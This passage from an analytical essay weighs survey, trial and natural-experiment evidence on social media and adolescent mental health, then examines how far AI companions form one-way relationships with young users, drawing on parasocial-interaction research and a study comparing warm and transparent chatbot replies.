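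This reply weakens Odgers' claim but does not establish Haidt and Rausch's own. They call the longitudinal evidence "clear and consistent", yet in an endnote they mention a new study by Cheng and colleagues in which social media use did not predict later symptoms in either sex. They have asked for its data. In *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care*, Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski (2026) describe longitudinal results as generally small or mixed. Showing that social media use came before symptoms also does not rule out confounding. If her parents' divorce first leads a girl to use social media more and then makes her depressed six months later, her social media use will predict her depression without having caused it.

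Most of these studies also rely on adolescents' own estimates of their hours of use, which are inaccurate. In PISA, the hours pupils reported for separate online activities added up to more than three times the total they gave elsewhere in the survey. Random errors usually make a real association look weaker. But if unhappy teenagers overestimate their use more than happy ones do, the errors could create an association.

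### One correlation, two descriptions

Much of the quarrel is about whether the associations are large enough to matter, and the same data can make them look negligible or alarming. Take girls in the 47 PISA countries. The correlation between their hours on social media and their life satisfaction is r = −0.084. The square of r gives the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relation with the other accounts for:

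r² = (−0.084)² ≈ 0.007

Hours of use thus account for 0.7% of the variation in girls' life satisfaction, leaving more than 99% to everything else.

In the analysis by Twenge's team, girls who use social media for seven hours or more are 49% more likely to report low satisfaction (a score of 0 to 4) than girls who use it for less than an hour. If 20 in every 100 light users report low satisfaction, which is close to what the averages and spreads imply, then about 30 in every 100 of the heaviest users do.

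Both descriptions are correct. The correlation covers every girl, and most girls are moderate users whose happiness varies for reasons unrelated to their phones. The relative risk compares only the heaviest and lightest users, and counts only the unhappiest in each group. For policy, the number of girls affected is also useful. The heaviest users make up 7.8% of the girls, so ten extra cases per hundred of them come to about eight per thousand girls overall. Even if social media caused the entire difference, these cases would add only a small fraction to the number of unhappy girls, though in a country with a million girls of that age there would be about 8,000 of them.

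Twenge and her colleagues argue that the correlation coefficient, r, is also the wrong measure when the relationship is curved. Among boys in Central and Eastern Europe, the correlation between social media use and satisfaction is −0.01, even though the heaviest users are 59% more likely than light users to report low satisfaction. Heavy users there are also more likely to report complete satisfaction, so the two extremes cancel out in the correlation. They add that the correlation between missing the polio vaccine and developing paralytic polio is only 0.01, although the unvaccinated were 3.56 times as likely to develop it.

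The polio example shows that an important effect can have a small r, but it makes the case against social media look stronger than it is. Paralytic polio was rare even among the unvaccinated, which keeps r close to zero however well a vaccine works, whereas low life satisfaction is common. Researchers also tested the vaccine in a randomised trial, so they knew what caused the difference. Restating a correlation as a relative risk does not remove confounding.

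### The dispute over small correlations

In 2019, Orben and Andrew Przybylski of the Oxford Internet Institute analysed three large surveys and found only a very small negative association between digital technology use and adolescent wellbeing. In 2022, Jeff Hancock and colleagues reviewed 226 studies and found practically no association between social media use and overall wellbeing (r = 0.01). Haidt and Rausch respond that such studies combine things that should be analysed separately. Some of the "wellbeing" questions in the surveys Orben and Przybylski used were about whether a child shares toys or generally obeys adults. In Hancock's review, the correlation was 0.13 for depression alone and 0.18 for anxiety alone. Twenge, Haidt and colleagues reanalysed one of the datasets from the 2019 study, looking only at social media and symptoms of depression and anxiety, and found typical associations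 of about −0.20 for girls and −0.04 for boys.

The objection is reasonable, since Haidt never claimed that Instagram makes children less willing to share with other children. But researchers who can choose among many outcomes and subgroups after seeing the results will tend to find larger associations in some of them. Studies are therefore most useful when researchers choose the outcome in advance and publish whatever they find. Even a correlation of −0.20 accounts for only 4% of the variation, so readers who judge by that measure will still consider the association small.

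Helliwell and colleagues raise a different doubt by comparing social media use with the feeling of belonging at school. Among girls in the 47 countries, belonging correlates with life satisfaction at 0.34, about four times as strongly as social media use does. Among boys, it correlates 14 times as strongly. They also compared girls at the 10th and 90th percentiles of each measure. The difference in life satisfaction was four times as large for belonging as for social media use in the UK and Ireland, and six times as large across all 47 countries.

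Some of this gap is probably an artefact, because belonging and life satisfaction are both feelings, and a girl who is miserable on the day of the survey is likely to mark both low. The editors accept that feedback inflates both correlations. A legislature can also restrict social media more easily than it can make pupils feel they belong. Still, if belonging matters this much, an AI companion that drew a pupil away from her classmates could harm her more than her hours of use would suggest, and one that helped her to approach them might do some good.

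### From harmed individuals to a harmed generation

Haidt and Rausch argue that if social media harms enough adolescents, the harm must show up in national figures. They estimate that 39 million Americans aged 10 to 19 use social media and multiply this number by the rates of various harms. In one of Instagram's internal surveys, for example, 13% of users aged 13 to 15 had received unwanted sexual advances in the previous week. From this, Haidt and Rausch calculate that 5.7 million adolescents are affected each week, though 13% of 39 million is 5.1 million. The more serious problem is that they apply a rate for young teenagers on one platform to everyone from 10 to 19 on any platform. To explain a rise in the national figures, they would also have to subtract the bullying and harassment that adolescents suffered before they had smartphones.

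The Bradford figures suggest that individual correlations can explain only part of the trend. Even if the association were entirely causal, limiting use to one hour a day would lower the share of pupils above the clinical threshold from 10.7% to about 8.5%, a reduction of a fifth. Recorded anxiety among British girls more than quadrupled. Greater awareness and more diagnosis may explain some of that increase, but a fifth of current cases would fall far short of accounting for the rest.

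Haidt and Rausch reply that comparing heavy and light users misses any harm that falls on both. Once a whole class has moved its social life online, even a girl without an account finds that nobody meets after school. They add that a few years of heavy use during puberty may do lasting damage, and cite research by Orben and colleagues that found girls most sensitive at 11 to 13 and boys at 14 to 15. The reasoning is sound, and it makes the historical claim more plausible than the individual correlations alone would. But Latin American teenagers moved online too, and young people there rate their lives higher than they did before. The evidence for the historical claim is therefore much weaker than the evidence that heavy use is correlated with poorer mental health today.

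### Three official reviews

Governments and parents usually learn about this research from official summaries, which disagree. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski compared three American summaries from 2023 and 2024. The Surgeon General, the US government's chief public health spokesman, found too little evidence to call social media sufficiently safe and urged limits on children's access. The National Academies found that research did not support the conclusion that social media changes adolescent health at the population level, and warned against making claims that go beyond the data. The American Psychological Association concluded that social media is not inherently harmful or beneficial.

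The three bodies cited 617 different journal articles between them, but only four, less than 1%, appeared in all three reviews. This is partly because the reviews differed in length. The National Academies cited 527 articles and the Surgeon General 64, so even a perfect overlap could not have exceeded about 12%. Even so, four is a small share of the 64 articles that could have appeared in all three.

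The reviews drew on similar kinds of research, so their choice of articles does not seem to explain the disagreement. Of the 355 articles that dealt mainly with social media, only about 17% used methods that could plausibly show causation. The reviews differed more in how carefully they used their sources. For instance, the psychologists' association supported a claim about the dangers of endless scrolling with a study of self-control among Mexican-American teenagers that did not examine social media. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski rate the National Academies' review as the most careful. Przybylski has long argued that the associations are small, so he is not neutral, but readers can check the faulty citations themselves.

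The Surgeon General and the National Academies contradict each other less than their recommendations suggest. The same research could fail to meet both of their standards, since the Surgeon General looked for proof that the platforms were safe and the National Academies looked for proof that the platforms had changed the health of a population.

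## Social media and adolescent mental health: experiments and natural experiments

Unlike surveys, experiments can rule out the possibility that trouble at home causes both heavy social media use and depression. In a randomised controlled trial, researchers randomly assign participants to cut down on social media or carry on as before. With enough people, the two groups will be alike on average in everything else, including family troubles that nobody measured. If the group that cut down ends up less depressed by more than chance would explain, something about being in that group must be the reason.

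Something other than social media may cause the difference between the groups in these experiments. Patients in a drug trial usually don't know whether they are taking the drug or a dummy pill, but a student who has given up Instagram knows it. She has probably read that Instagram is bad for her, and she reports her own mood at the end. If she feels better because she expected to, or says she does to please the researchers, the trial will exaggerate the effect. Participants who secretly keep scrolling make the effect look smaller.

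Most participants are also young adults, most trials last no more than a few weeks, and participants usually give up social media while their friends stay on it. Haidt and Rausch think that brief trials with college students could therefore vastly underestimate the effects of years of heavy use during puberty. That is possible, but these trials cannot confirm it, because they measure the effects of quitting as a young adult, and quitting would not undo any lasting harm done during puberty.

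### The pooled results

*Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (May, Malouff and Meynadier, 2025) is a meta-analysis, which combines the results of several studies and gives more weight to the more precise ones. It covers ten randomised trials with 1,491 participants. Their average age was 24, and three-quarters were female. People who cut down on social media or quit had depression scores 0.28 standard deviations lower than people who did not. After an adjustment for trials that may have gone unpublished, the difference was 0.25, with a plausible range of 0.10 to 0.41.

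To turn 0.25 into odds, imagine picking one person at random from each group. If cutting down did nothing, the person who cut down would have the milder symptoms half the time. With an effect size of d, and scores that follow a bell curve, the chance is

P = Φ(d / √2) = Φ(0.25 / 1.41) ≈ 0.57

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. The odds therefore move from 50:50 to 57:43. Or suppose that 20 in every 100 people would otherwise score above some threshold for depression. If everyone's score fell by 0.25 standard deviations, about 14 would.

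The effect varied between trials, and chance explains only about half of that variation. May and colleagues had expected longer interventions, and those covering more platforms, to work better, but found no sign of either. Limiting use had twice the effect of giving it up completely, though with only ten trials this could be chance. They also left out six studies whose authors had not published enough data and did not reply to them.

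Other meta-analyses have produced different results. The largest that Haidt and Rausch cite, by Burnell and colleagues, covers 32 trials and 5,544 people. The psychologist Chris Ferguson pooled 27 studies and found an effect of 0.088, not statistically distinguishable from zero. He concluded that the experiments undermine the claim that less time on social media would improve adolescent mental health. Thrul and colleagues then split Ferguson's studies by duration.

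| Analysis | Outcome | Effect size | Chance that a person who cut down is better off |
|---|---|---|---|
| May and colleagues | Depression | 0.25 | 57% |
| Burnell and colleagues | Depression | 0.19 | 55% |
| Burnell and colleagues | Anxiety | 0.28 | 58% |
| Ferguson | Mixed measures | 0.088 | 52% |
| Thrul and colleagues, over one week | Mixed measures | 0.156 | 54% |
| Thrul and colleagues, under one week | Mixed measures | −0.175 | 45% |

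Haidt and Rausch argue that reducing social media use has a real benefit that Ferguson's average obscures. They think people who stop for a day or two have something like withdrawal, with irritability and cravings, and improve only later. They also object that Ferguson, like Hancock, combined different outcomes, and that some of the studies he included did not test a reduction in social media use. Another researcher used Ferguson's data and found an effect of 0.22 on symptoms such as depression and anxiety. Haidt and Rausch dismiss a third meta-analysis, in which Lemahieu and colleagues found no significant effect on mood or life satisfaction, because most of its trials lasted about a week or less.

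The Happier Lives Institute, a research organisation that compares ways of improving wellbeing, disagrees. In *What are the Top 10 happiest countries in 2026?* (2026), its researchers treat every measure of mental wellbeing as about equally informative, so they count the null result. They conclude that the trials suggest using less social media is good for people but do not settle the question.

Trials that measured depression and anxiety are the most relevant to Haidt's claim, but their results also depend on the analysts' choices. Burnell's figure for anxiety is 0.17 with all studies included and 0.28 without those the team considered problematic. The withdrawal theory is plausible, but it predicts better results from longer trials, and May's team found no such pattern.

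The size of the trials' effect is also puzzling, because it is larger than the Bradford survey would suggest. An effect of 0.25 among the Bradford pupils would cut the share above the clinical threshold from 10.7% to about 6.8%, while the survey's correlation implies that a limit of one hour a day would cut it only to 8.5%. If confounding and reverse causation inflate correlations, trials should find smaller effects than surveys do. Perhaps pupils' inaccurate estimates of their hours weakened the correlation, young adults respond differently, or participants' expectations inflated the trial results.

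Haidt and Rausch infer too much from these numbers. From Burnell's effect of 0.22 on wellbeing, they calculate that two weeks of reduced use by young adults could lower the rate of clinical depression by about a third. The arithmetic is correct if everyone's score rises equally, but it uses the answers of volunteers who knew they had cut down to predict the effect on a whole population. Haidt and Rausch also note that childhood maltreatment has an effect of similar size on depression, but this compares a few weeks' change in questionnaire scores with harm that can last for decades.

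### A detox without a control group

News reports often treat before-and-after studies as if they were trials. In one such study, *Social Media Detox and Youth Mental Health*, Calvert, Cipriani and colleagues (2025) tracked 373 people in the United States aged 18 to 24 for two weeks, then invited them to stay off Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and X for a week. The 295 who accepted cut their daily use from 1.9 hours to half an hour. Their depression scores fell by 24.8%, their anxiety scores by 16.1% and their insomnia scores by 14.5%.

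The study did not randomly assign people to the detox, and it compared them only with their earlier selves. Some would have felt better that week anyway, for instance because exams had ended, and people who feel unusually low when a study begins tend to drift back towards their normal mood. A randomised control group would have gone through the same changes, so researchers could have subtracted them. Without one, the 24.8% figure combines the effect of the detox with the effects of everything else that happened.

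The reduction was also small in absolute terms. The typical participant scored 4 on a depression scale from 0 to 27, which counts as minimal depression, so a 25% reduction is about one point. Two-thirds of those in the detox still opened Instagram during the week, and their total screen time rose slightly, so they seem to have replaced some of their scrolling with other uses of the phone.

Before the study's detox, hours of use recorded by the phone correlated weakly, if at all, with symptoms. Participants' own reports of compulsive or otherwise problematic use had a correlation of 0.48 with depression. Losing control of one's phone use may do more harm than the hours themselves, or depressed people may judge their habits more harshly.

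### What the companies found

Social media companies have better data than outside researchers, and lawsuits and whistleblowers have made some of their findings public. In a 2021 Instagram survey that Haidt and Rausch cite, 10.8% of users aged 13 to 15 reported being bullied in the previous week, and 8.4% reported seeing someone harm themselves or threaten to during that week. Facebook estimated that compulsive use of its platform affected the sleep, work, parenting or relationships of 12.5% of its users.

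Meta, which owns both platforms, also questioned more than 1,000 psychiatrists, psychologists, therapists and social workers. 78% said that social media worsens depressive disorders in their patients, and 81% said the same of anxiety disorders. Clinicians see the young people who are doing badly, so they have little basis for judging the effect on everyone else. The Instagram survey bears more directly on whether the product is safe, because the experiences users reported are harmful in themselves, even if some of these users would otherwise have been bullied at school.

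In 2020, Meta also ran a trial, code-named Project Mercury, in which it and the research firm Nielsen asked a randomly selected group of users to deactivate Facebook for a week. According to Meta's summary, which came out in a lawsuit by US school districts, people who stopped using Facebook "reported lower feelings of depression, anxiety, loneliness, and social comparison". Meta then called off further work, saying the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the results. One employee reportedly warned that burying the results would resemble what tobacco companies had done.

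Meta's scientific objection is reasonable. People who have read for years that Facebook is bad for them may expect to feel better without it, and such expectations could bias any trial in which participants know what they have given up. But Meta could have designed a better study, for example by secretly varying what people saw in their feeds, which no outsider can do. Haidt and Rausch are not entirely consistent either. They call Mercury's single week "sustained abstention", but they discount Lemahieu's null result partly because the trials were too short, even though those trials lasted about as long.

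The episode matters for premise 6, that makers must prove their products safe. A company that is free to stop a study after an unwelcome result and keep the findings to itself can't supply convincing proof of safety. A rule requiring such proof would therefore have to let outsiders see all the results, including those of abandoned studies.

### Quitting alone and quitting together

Hunt Allcott and colleagues asked 2,743 Facebook users how much they would want to be paid to deactivate their accounts for a month. The median answer was $100. The team then took the 61% who would accept less than $102 and randomly assigned half of them to deactivate for four weeks. Those who deactivated became happier, more satisfied with their lives, less anxious and less depressed, although the improvement was small, at 25–40% of what therapy usually achieves. They did worse on only one measure, knowledge of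 politics.

Afterwards, participants still wanted about $86 to stay away for another month. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein finds it odd that people would demand money for a second good month. He suggests that they may have hardly noticed the improvement, or may have only adjusted their first answer. They may also value things that do not make them happier, such as staying in touch with friends.

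Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found another explanation. They asked several hundred US college students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. To quit alone, students wanted an average of $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. But they would have paid an average of $28 and $10, respectively, to have all participants at their college, including themselves, deactivate. By this measure, almost two-thirds of active TikTok users and almost half of active Instagram users would be better off if the platform did not exist.

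Bursztyn's team calls this a product trap, meaning that people use a product they wish did not exist because being the only one without it would be worse. The average student values being on TikTok with everyone else $59 more than being off it alone, and values a campus where nobody uses TikTok $28 more than being on it with everyone else. Compared with a campus without TikTok, the average student is therefore $28 worse off using it with everyone else and $87 (59 + 28) worse off being the only one who quits.

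If this is right, trials in which one person quits underestimate the effect of a shared limit. The Happier Lives Institute raises this objection to its own reading of the trials, noting that social media could still be bad for people even if quitting alone made them feel worse. It also warns that nobody has yet replicated Bursztyn's study. The amounts are averages from students, some of whom do benefit from the platforms, and what people would pay does not measure their mental health.

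The trap applies much less to AI companions, because leaving Replika doesn't make anyone miss their friends' plans. Trials on individuals should therefore be more informative about companions than about social media.

### When a whole campus or town goes online

Natural experiments can show what happens when a platform reaches everyone at once. Researchers look for an event that changed some people's circumstances and not others', for reasons unrelated to their mental health. Facebook's staged opening to US colleges between 2004 and 2006 was one such event. Braghieri and colleagues compared the change in students' mental health at colleges that had just received Facebook with the change over the same period at colleges that did not have it yet. This comparison removes the effects of fixed differences between the colleges and of anything that affected them all. It works only if students' mental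 health would have changed in the same way at both groups of colleges without Facebook.

After Facebook arrived, students' mental health worsened by 0.09 standard deviations. By the same translation as before, that would raise the number of students above a threshold from 20 in 100 to between 22 and 23. The researchers traced the effect to unfavourable comparisons with other students. Their estimate is for the arrival of one platform on whole campuses, whereas Ferguson's similar figure of 0.088 is an average over trials in which individuals mostly cut down their use. The Happier Lives Institute considers the Facebook study the strongest single piece of evidence against social media.

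The institute points out that it found the same effect, 0.09, for cash transfers to people in extreme poverty. But, as Haidt and Rausch acknowledge, Facebook was then a text-based site that college students used on desktop computers. It had no feed of short videos chosen by an algorithm, and 13-year-olds weren't using it on phones in bed. Today's platforms could affect younger users much more strongly, or in different ways.

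The arrival of broadband gives more recent evidence on a wider range of ages. Because high-speed internet reached some areas years before others, economists can compare them:

- In Germany, self-reported mental health declined, with women worse affected.
- In Italy, hospitals diagnosed more mental disorders among the young.
- In Spain, adolescents received more mental health diagnoses, especially girls.
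- In England, adolescent wellbeing fell, most of all among those online for more than five hours a day.
- In the United States, one study found higher suicide rates. Another linked broadband to suicidal behaviour among teenagers between 2009 and 2019, together with cyberbullying and dissatisfaction with their bodies among girls and lost sleep among boys.

Broadband brings games, pornography, streaming and online shopping as well as social media, so these studies can't isolate social media's effects. Haidt and Rausch found one study with the opposite result. In it, Johnson and Persico link the spread of broadband in the United States between 2000 and 2008 to fewer suicides and better mental and physical health, which they attribute mainly to stronger local economies. Most of that period came before teenagers had social media on their phones, so the result fits Haidt and Rausch's account fairly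 well. But it also shows that broadband can affect mental health without social media, which weakens the other studies as evidence against the platforms.

Ozkok, Rosborough and Malloy, writing in the same volume as Haidt and Rausch, used local internet speeds to estimate the effect of internet use on wellbeing in 30 European countries between 2016 and 2024. They found a strongly negative effect for Generation Z (people born from the mid-1990s on), almost no effect for middle-aged people and a slightly positive effect for the oldest group. Internet use appeared beneficial where few of a person's peers used social media, and increasingly harmful as more of them did. A product trap would produce this pattern, but areas with fast connections may also differ in other ways that affect young people's wellbeing.

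### Trials in adolescents themselves

Hardly any of this experimental evidence comes from adolescents under 16, the group that most proposed laws concern. Among studies of distressed people, Davis and Goldfield's came closest to that age. They asked a randomly chosen half of their 220 participants, aged 17 to 25, to limit social media to one hour a day for three weeks. In that group, depression, anxiety and the fear of missing out decreased and sleep improved, in both men and women.

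For *Social Media Intervention Research 2026* (2026), Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology commissioned interviews with 309 teenagers aged 13 to 17 and their parents before and after a month of restrictions in May 2026. One group limited each social media app to 15 minutes a day, another blocked the apps from 9pm to 7am, a third deleted them, and a control group changed nothing. Many teenagers in the restricted groups reported better sleep, concentration and family life. The overnight block was the easiest to enforce, and many families kept it. Deleting the apps helped concentration most but cut teenagers off from the group chats where friends made plans.

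The interviews cannot show that the restrictions caused the improvements. Families' preferences partly determined the groups, some participants switched groups, and the month included a school holiday with good weather. Some teenagers got round the limits with laptops or old phones. DSIT cautions that the loneliness teenagers described came from being restricted while their friends were still online. Like the college students in Bursztyn's study, they were more willing to accept limits that applied to everybody.

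A trial in Bradford, where Pickavance and colleagues ran their survey, should give much better evidence. Amy Orben and Dan Lewer lead the trial. In *Bradford will be the site of the world's first major trial*, the Bradford Institute for Health Research calls it the first trial of social media limits among healthy teenagers. According to its ISRCTN registry entry, *The IRL Trial* (2026), the team plans to recruit 4,500 pupils aged 12 to 15 from 10 to 12 schools. The team will randomly choose which year groups get an app that limits social media to an hour a day and blocks it from 9pm to 7am. The others will install the same app without the limits. After six weeks, the researchers will compare the two groups' anxiety, which they have named in advance as the main outcome.

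Whole year groups share the limit, so a pupil's classmates will often be offline when she is, except those who don't join the study. The pupils will still know which group they are in, and six weeks is too short to reveal the effect of growing up with or without social media. Enrolment was due to run from September 2026 to March 2027, with completion at the end of May, so there are no results yet. A smaller trial, PeerScreen, applies the same idea to groups of friends. Its protocol, *Effects of reducing screen media use on mental health, sleep, physical activity*, describes a plan to assign 80 groups of two to six friends, aged 13 to 24, either to four weeks of reduced screen use or to a control group. The trial limits phones, televisions and computers together, so it will provide less evidence about social media in particular.

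The largest test will be a natural experiment in Britain, which plans to bar under-16s from social media, as Australia has done since December 2025. IBTimes UK's *UK Under-16 Social Media Ban* (2026) reports that the research charity Wellcome is spending £9.3 million on ten projects that will follow more than 300,000 young people before and after the change. Because the rule will apply to all British under-16s at once, researchers will have to compare them with slightly older teenagers or with children abroad, and neither is a perfect control group. But if most under-16s comply, the projects can measure what happens when young people and their friends all leave social media together.

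## What makes a relationship with a machine one-way

Haidt's greatest fear about AI companions is the bond between a young person and a chatbot, and studies of social media offer little evidence about it. He begins Premise 5 of his argument by claiming that this bond is one-way, meaning that the user may care about the companion, but the companion does not care about the user.

Psychologists described one-way bonds long before chatbots. In 1956, Donald Horton and Richard Wohl wrote about radio and television hosts who spoke to their audience as if to a friend. They coined the term "parasocial interaction" for this exchange between host and viewer. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) uses their phrase "seeming face-to-face relationship" in a discussion of AI agents. AURA Lab's reference entry *parasocial interaction* gives the example of a viewer who talks back to a news anchor, misses the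 anchor on holidays and may grieve when the anchor retires, though the two have never met.

*How Do Fans Use AI Social Chatbots?* points out that media figures generally have no means of addressing each fan individually and may not know that a particular fan exists. A chatbot replies to each user individually and can discuss something as specific as a quarrel that evening. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) treats this ability to "talk back" as the key difference, because it makes people readier to respond to the program as they would to a person.

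Researchers disagree about whether the older term "parasocial" fits relationships with chatbots. Neugnot-Cerioli keeps it for interaction that feels social but lacks reciprocity. Liu, in a 2025 review cited in *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold*, warns against applying it uncritically, since chatbots reciprocate and adapt far more than a television host could. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of role-play with chatbots, calls this responsiveness an "illusion of reciprocity" and suggests that it could make the bond more powerful than one with a celebrity. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) describes the bond with a chatbot as a distinctive "relationship-like form" that is neither ordinary friendship nor mere tool use.

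The term "one-way" is confusing partly because it covers several things. Conversation runs both ways, but needs, risk, knowledge and adaptation each run in only one direction.

### Needs, risk, knowledge and adaptation

A companion has no needs that its user can meet. *What we still don't know about AI and children's relationships* (Shah and Murphy-Reuter, 2026) observes that it does not need comforting and has no feelings to hurt. It can still act as if it had needs. The paper describes two children, aged 5 and 6, who named their AI plush toy Gremmy. When its battery ran out, the toy told the 5-year-old to find a charger, and he began searching the house without any suggestion that he ask an adult. He was trying to help, though nobody would have suffered if he had given up.

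An AI companion also risks nothing when it promises to stand by a girl, though its maker could lose a customer or face a lawsuit. A friend who takes her side against the rest of the class may lose other friends over it, which is why the friend's loyalty means something.

Knowledge is also unequal. The software keeps notes on the user, but the user sees only part of the text that shapes its replies and knows the character only as somebody wrote it. The imbalance was reversed with television, where fans knew the habits of performers who knew nothing about them. Even a careful buyer may learn little about what a company does with the software's notes. When Cambridge researchers were choosing an AI toy to study, they found many makers' privacy practices unclear or missing important details, according to the University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children*.

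Finally, a companion adapts to its user without requiring the user to adapt. The psychologist Thao Ha argues in ASU News' *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows* (2026) that teenagers develop relationship skills through emotionally charged interactions with friends, partners and family. Neugnot-Cerioli describes a possible mechanism, in which a conversation that goes differently from what a teenager expected prompts him to revise his assumptions and change his behaviour. For example, a boy who teases a friend and sees him go quiet learns that the joke hurt, but he wouldn't learn this from a companion that laughs at everything. A developer could write a character that takes offence, but on many apps the boy could rewrite the character or start a new chat.

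### Diaries, dogs and therapists

Other things that children and adults confide in are one-way in some of these respects.

| | Has needs the person can meet | Has something to lose | Knows more about the person than the reverse | Adapts without asking for adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diary | No | No | No | No, it never changes |
| Dog | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Imaginary friend | Only invented ones | No | No | Yes |
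| Paid therapist | Few, apart from the fee | Yes | Yes | Largely |
| AI companion | Only simulated ones | No | Yes, through its maker | Yes |

Few parents worry about a diary, so a bond can't be harmful merely because the other side has no needs and nothing is at risk. Unlike a chatbot, though, a diary never replies, so it can't flatter a teenager or steer her towards anything. Her bond with a dog is more mutual than any she could have with a chatbot, even though the dog understands almost nothing she tells it, because the dog goes hungry if she forgets to feed it.

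An AI companion most resembles an imaginary friend, except that a company, rather than the child, supplies the companion's half of the conversation. It also resembles a therapist, who learns a client's worst fears while revealing little in return. People accept this because therapists have professional duties, can lose their licence, and work towards the client no longer needing them. A company that sells subscriptions has no such reason to want its users to leave.

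The hardest case is a boy who writes to a pen friend abroad for a year, takes comfort in the letters, and then discovers that software wrote them. The letters are the same as before, but he had mistakenly believed that someone looked forward to hearing from him. Whether a relationship is one-way therefore depends on what is at the other end, and asking users how close they feel can't show what is there.

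Most companion users, unlike him, know they are talking to software, but they too hear "I care" from something that, as far as anyone can show, does not care. A companion differs from a diary or an imaginary friend mainly in that a company holds the user's secrets and shapes the replies.

### Needing to be needed

Haidt focuses instead on the loss of being needed. His objection in a TED talk that "nobody depends on us" once machines meet our social needs assumes that people flourish only if they matter to others, and that they matter only if others need something from them. In the same talk, he gave the example of a seven-year-old in Utah whose mother let him go into a restaurant alone to fetch their lunch. The boy's legs were still shaking afterwards, but he wanted to do it again.

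Children probably like to be useful, but a companion takes nothing away from the boy in Utah unless it uses up time he would have spent running errands or replaces someone who would have asked him for help.

One-way bonds are also common in childhood and can do some good. Shah and Murphy-Reuter note that children have loved stuffed animals and television characters for generations. The developmental psychologist Sandra Calvert and her colleagues found that toddlers learned to nest cups in the right order more easily from Elmo, the *Sesame Street* puppet, than from a character they didn't know. Toddlers who had first played with a doll of the unfamiliar character also learned better from that character, especially if they had nursed the doll. Horton and Wohl thought that parasocial bonds added to most viewers' social lives, and that only some people used them as a substitute.

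The comparison with dolls isn't perfect. A girl with an ordinary doll has to decide that it is hungry and work out what would comfort it, so she practises thinking about somebody else's needs. A talking toy can tell her both. Gremmy's owners still tied a bow round its ear and tucked it into a doll's bed, so this kind of play is possible with a toy that talks. But a 15-year-old with a simulated boyfriend is not playing with dolls, and the harmlessness of teddy bears is little evidence that her relationship is harmless.

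### Two chatbots and a school project

A maker can decide how strongly a chatbot suggests that it cares. *I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025) examined which style young people prefer, using 284 pairs of US parents and children aged 11 to 15 recruited through an online research platform. The parents and children read two invented chats, in random order, about a pupil whose group had ignored the pupil's ideas for a school project.

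The two chats were 175 and 179 words long, and in both the chatbot encouraged the pupil to raise the matter with the group. In the relational version, the chatbot said that it hated what had happened, that it cared, and that it was always there to listen. In the transparent version, it said that AI doesn't experience feelings and talked about what many students feel and what research shows.

Of the 253 adolescents who expressed a view, 66.8% preferred the relational chatbot, 13.8% the transparent one, and 19.4% thought both equally good. Another 27 didn't want to talk to either. Parents were more likely to prefer the transparent chatbot for their child (28.8%), but most (53.4%) still preferred the relational one.

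The adolescents also rated each chatbot from 1 to 5. The effect sizes are in standard deviations of those ratings.

| Rating | Relational | Transparent | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness | 4.03 | 3.30 | 0.70 |
| Likeability | 4.38 | 3.77 | 0.67 |
| Emotional closeness | 3.62 | 2.83 | 0.61 |
| Helpfulness | 4.29 | 3.88 | 0.38 |
| Trust | 3.95 | 3.64 | 0.28 |

On average, before any adjustment, the adolescents rated the plain chatbot somewhat less helpful. Kim and colleagues conclude that they found both styles similarly helpful, because the difference was not statistically significant. If so, chatbots could be plainer with children without being less useful. But the gap in helpfulness is larger than the gap in trust, which did count as significant. In a direct comparison of the averages, chance alone would be unlikely to produce a gap of 0.41 points among so many readers. The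 lack of significance probably comes from the way the team's model adjusts for traits such as age.

The team then compared adolescents by the chatbot they preferred. The scales they used have an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10 in a reference population. Parents of adolescents who chose the relational chatbot reported weaker family relationships than parents of those who chose the transparent one (46.6 against 51.9). The adolescents who chose the relational chatbot also reported more stress (55.8 against 51.6) and more anxiety (51.3 against 44.9). Their friendships were weaker than those of adolescents who liked both chatbots equally, but not reliably weaker than those of adolescents who chose the transparent one. The groups did not differ clearly in depression.

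Kim and colleagues describe this as a special appeal to vulnerable adolescents, but the numbers are also consistent with a milder reading. Two-thirds of the adolescents chose the relational chatbot, and their anxiety was close to the reference average. The about 35 who preferred the plain chatbot were the unusual group, with anxiety markedly below average. Anxious adolescents may seek out warmth, or it may be that only very untroubled ones can do without it. A single survey also cannot show whether poor relationships lead adolescents to prefer warm chatbots or whether that preference leads to poor relationships.

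Reading a chat about somebody else's school project is also different from confiding in a chatbot for months, as the team acknowledges. The sample was unusual, because 58% of the adolescents had used a companion app, whereas Pew found 9% using Character.ai. The transparent chatbot was honest but also stiff, referring to itself as "it". No reader saw a warm chatbot that admitted it had no feelings, so the experiment cannot show whether readers disliked the honesty or the stiffness.

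### Who sees a person in the machine

Anthropomorphism is the habit of attributing human thoughts and feelings to things that are not human. *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (2026), a systematic review, found that children treated chatbots as friends, and even as parents, from early childhood through adolescence.

Within their narrower age range, Kim and colleagues found no relation between age and how human the chatbots seemed, though younger adolescents trusted the relational chatbot slightly more. Boys found it a little more human-like than girls did and felt closer to it. Some young adults seem to see chatbots as human-like too. Scientific American's *Teens Are Flocking to AI Chatbots. Is this Healthy?* cites a Stanford study in which 90% of students who used Replika thought their companion human-like. These students had chosen to use a companion, so the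 figure can't be generalized to all students.

Age may matter less than circumstances. Kim and colleagues draw on a theory that people who lack company are more inclined to see a mind in anything that responds to them. The theory would fit the finding that adolescents who liked the relational chatbot had weaker family relationships. If it is right, a rule based only on age would miss some of the people most likely to form a strong bond.

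Small children are strikingly willing to ask a machine about people. SmarterArticles' *Mum or the Machine* (2026) describes an experiment at Uppsala University in Sweden, in which children aged six and eight heard 21 questions and chose whether to put each one to a parent, who was waiting in a nearby room with a phone, or to ChatGPT, which spoke through a tablet. For questions about other people, such as what it means if someone looks at you a lot but says nothing, they chose ChatGPT more often. This is evidence that they trusted it as a source of information, and perhaps that they found a talking tablet novel, but a child who asks a machine such questions can still go to a parent for comfort.

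### AI toys and the bond with parents

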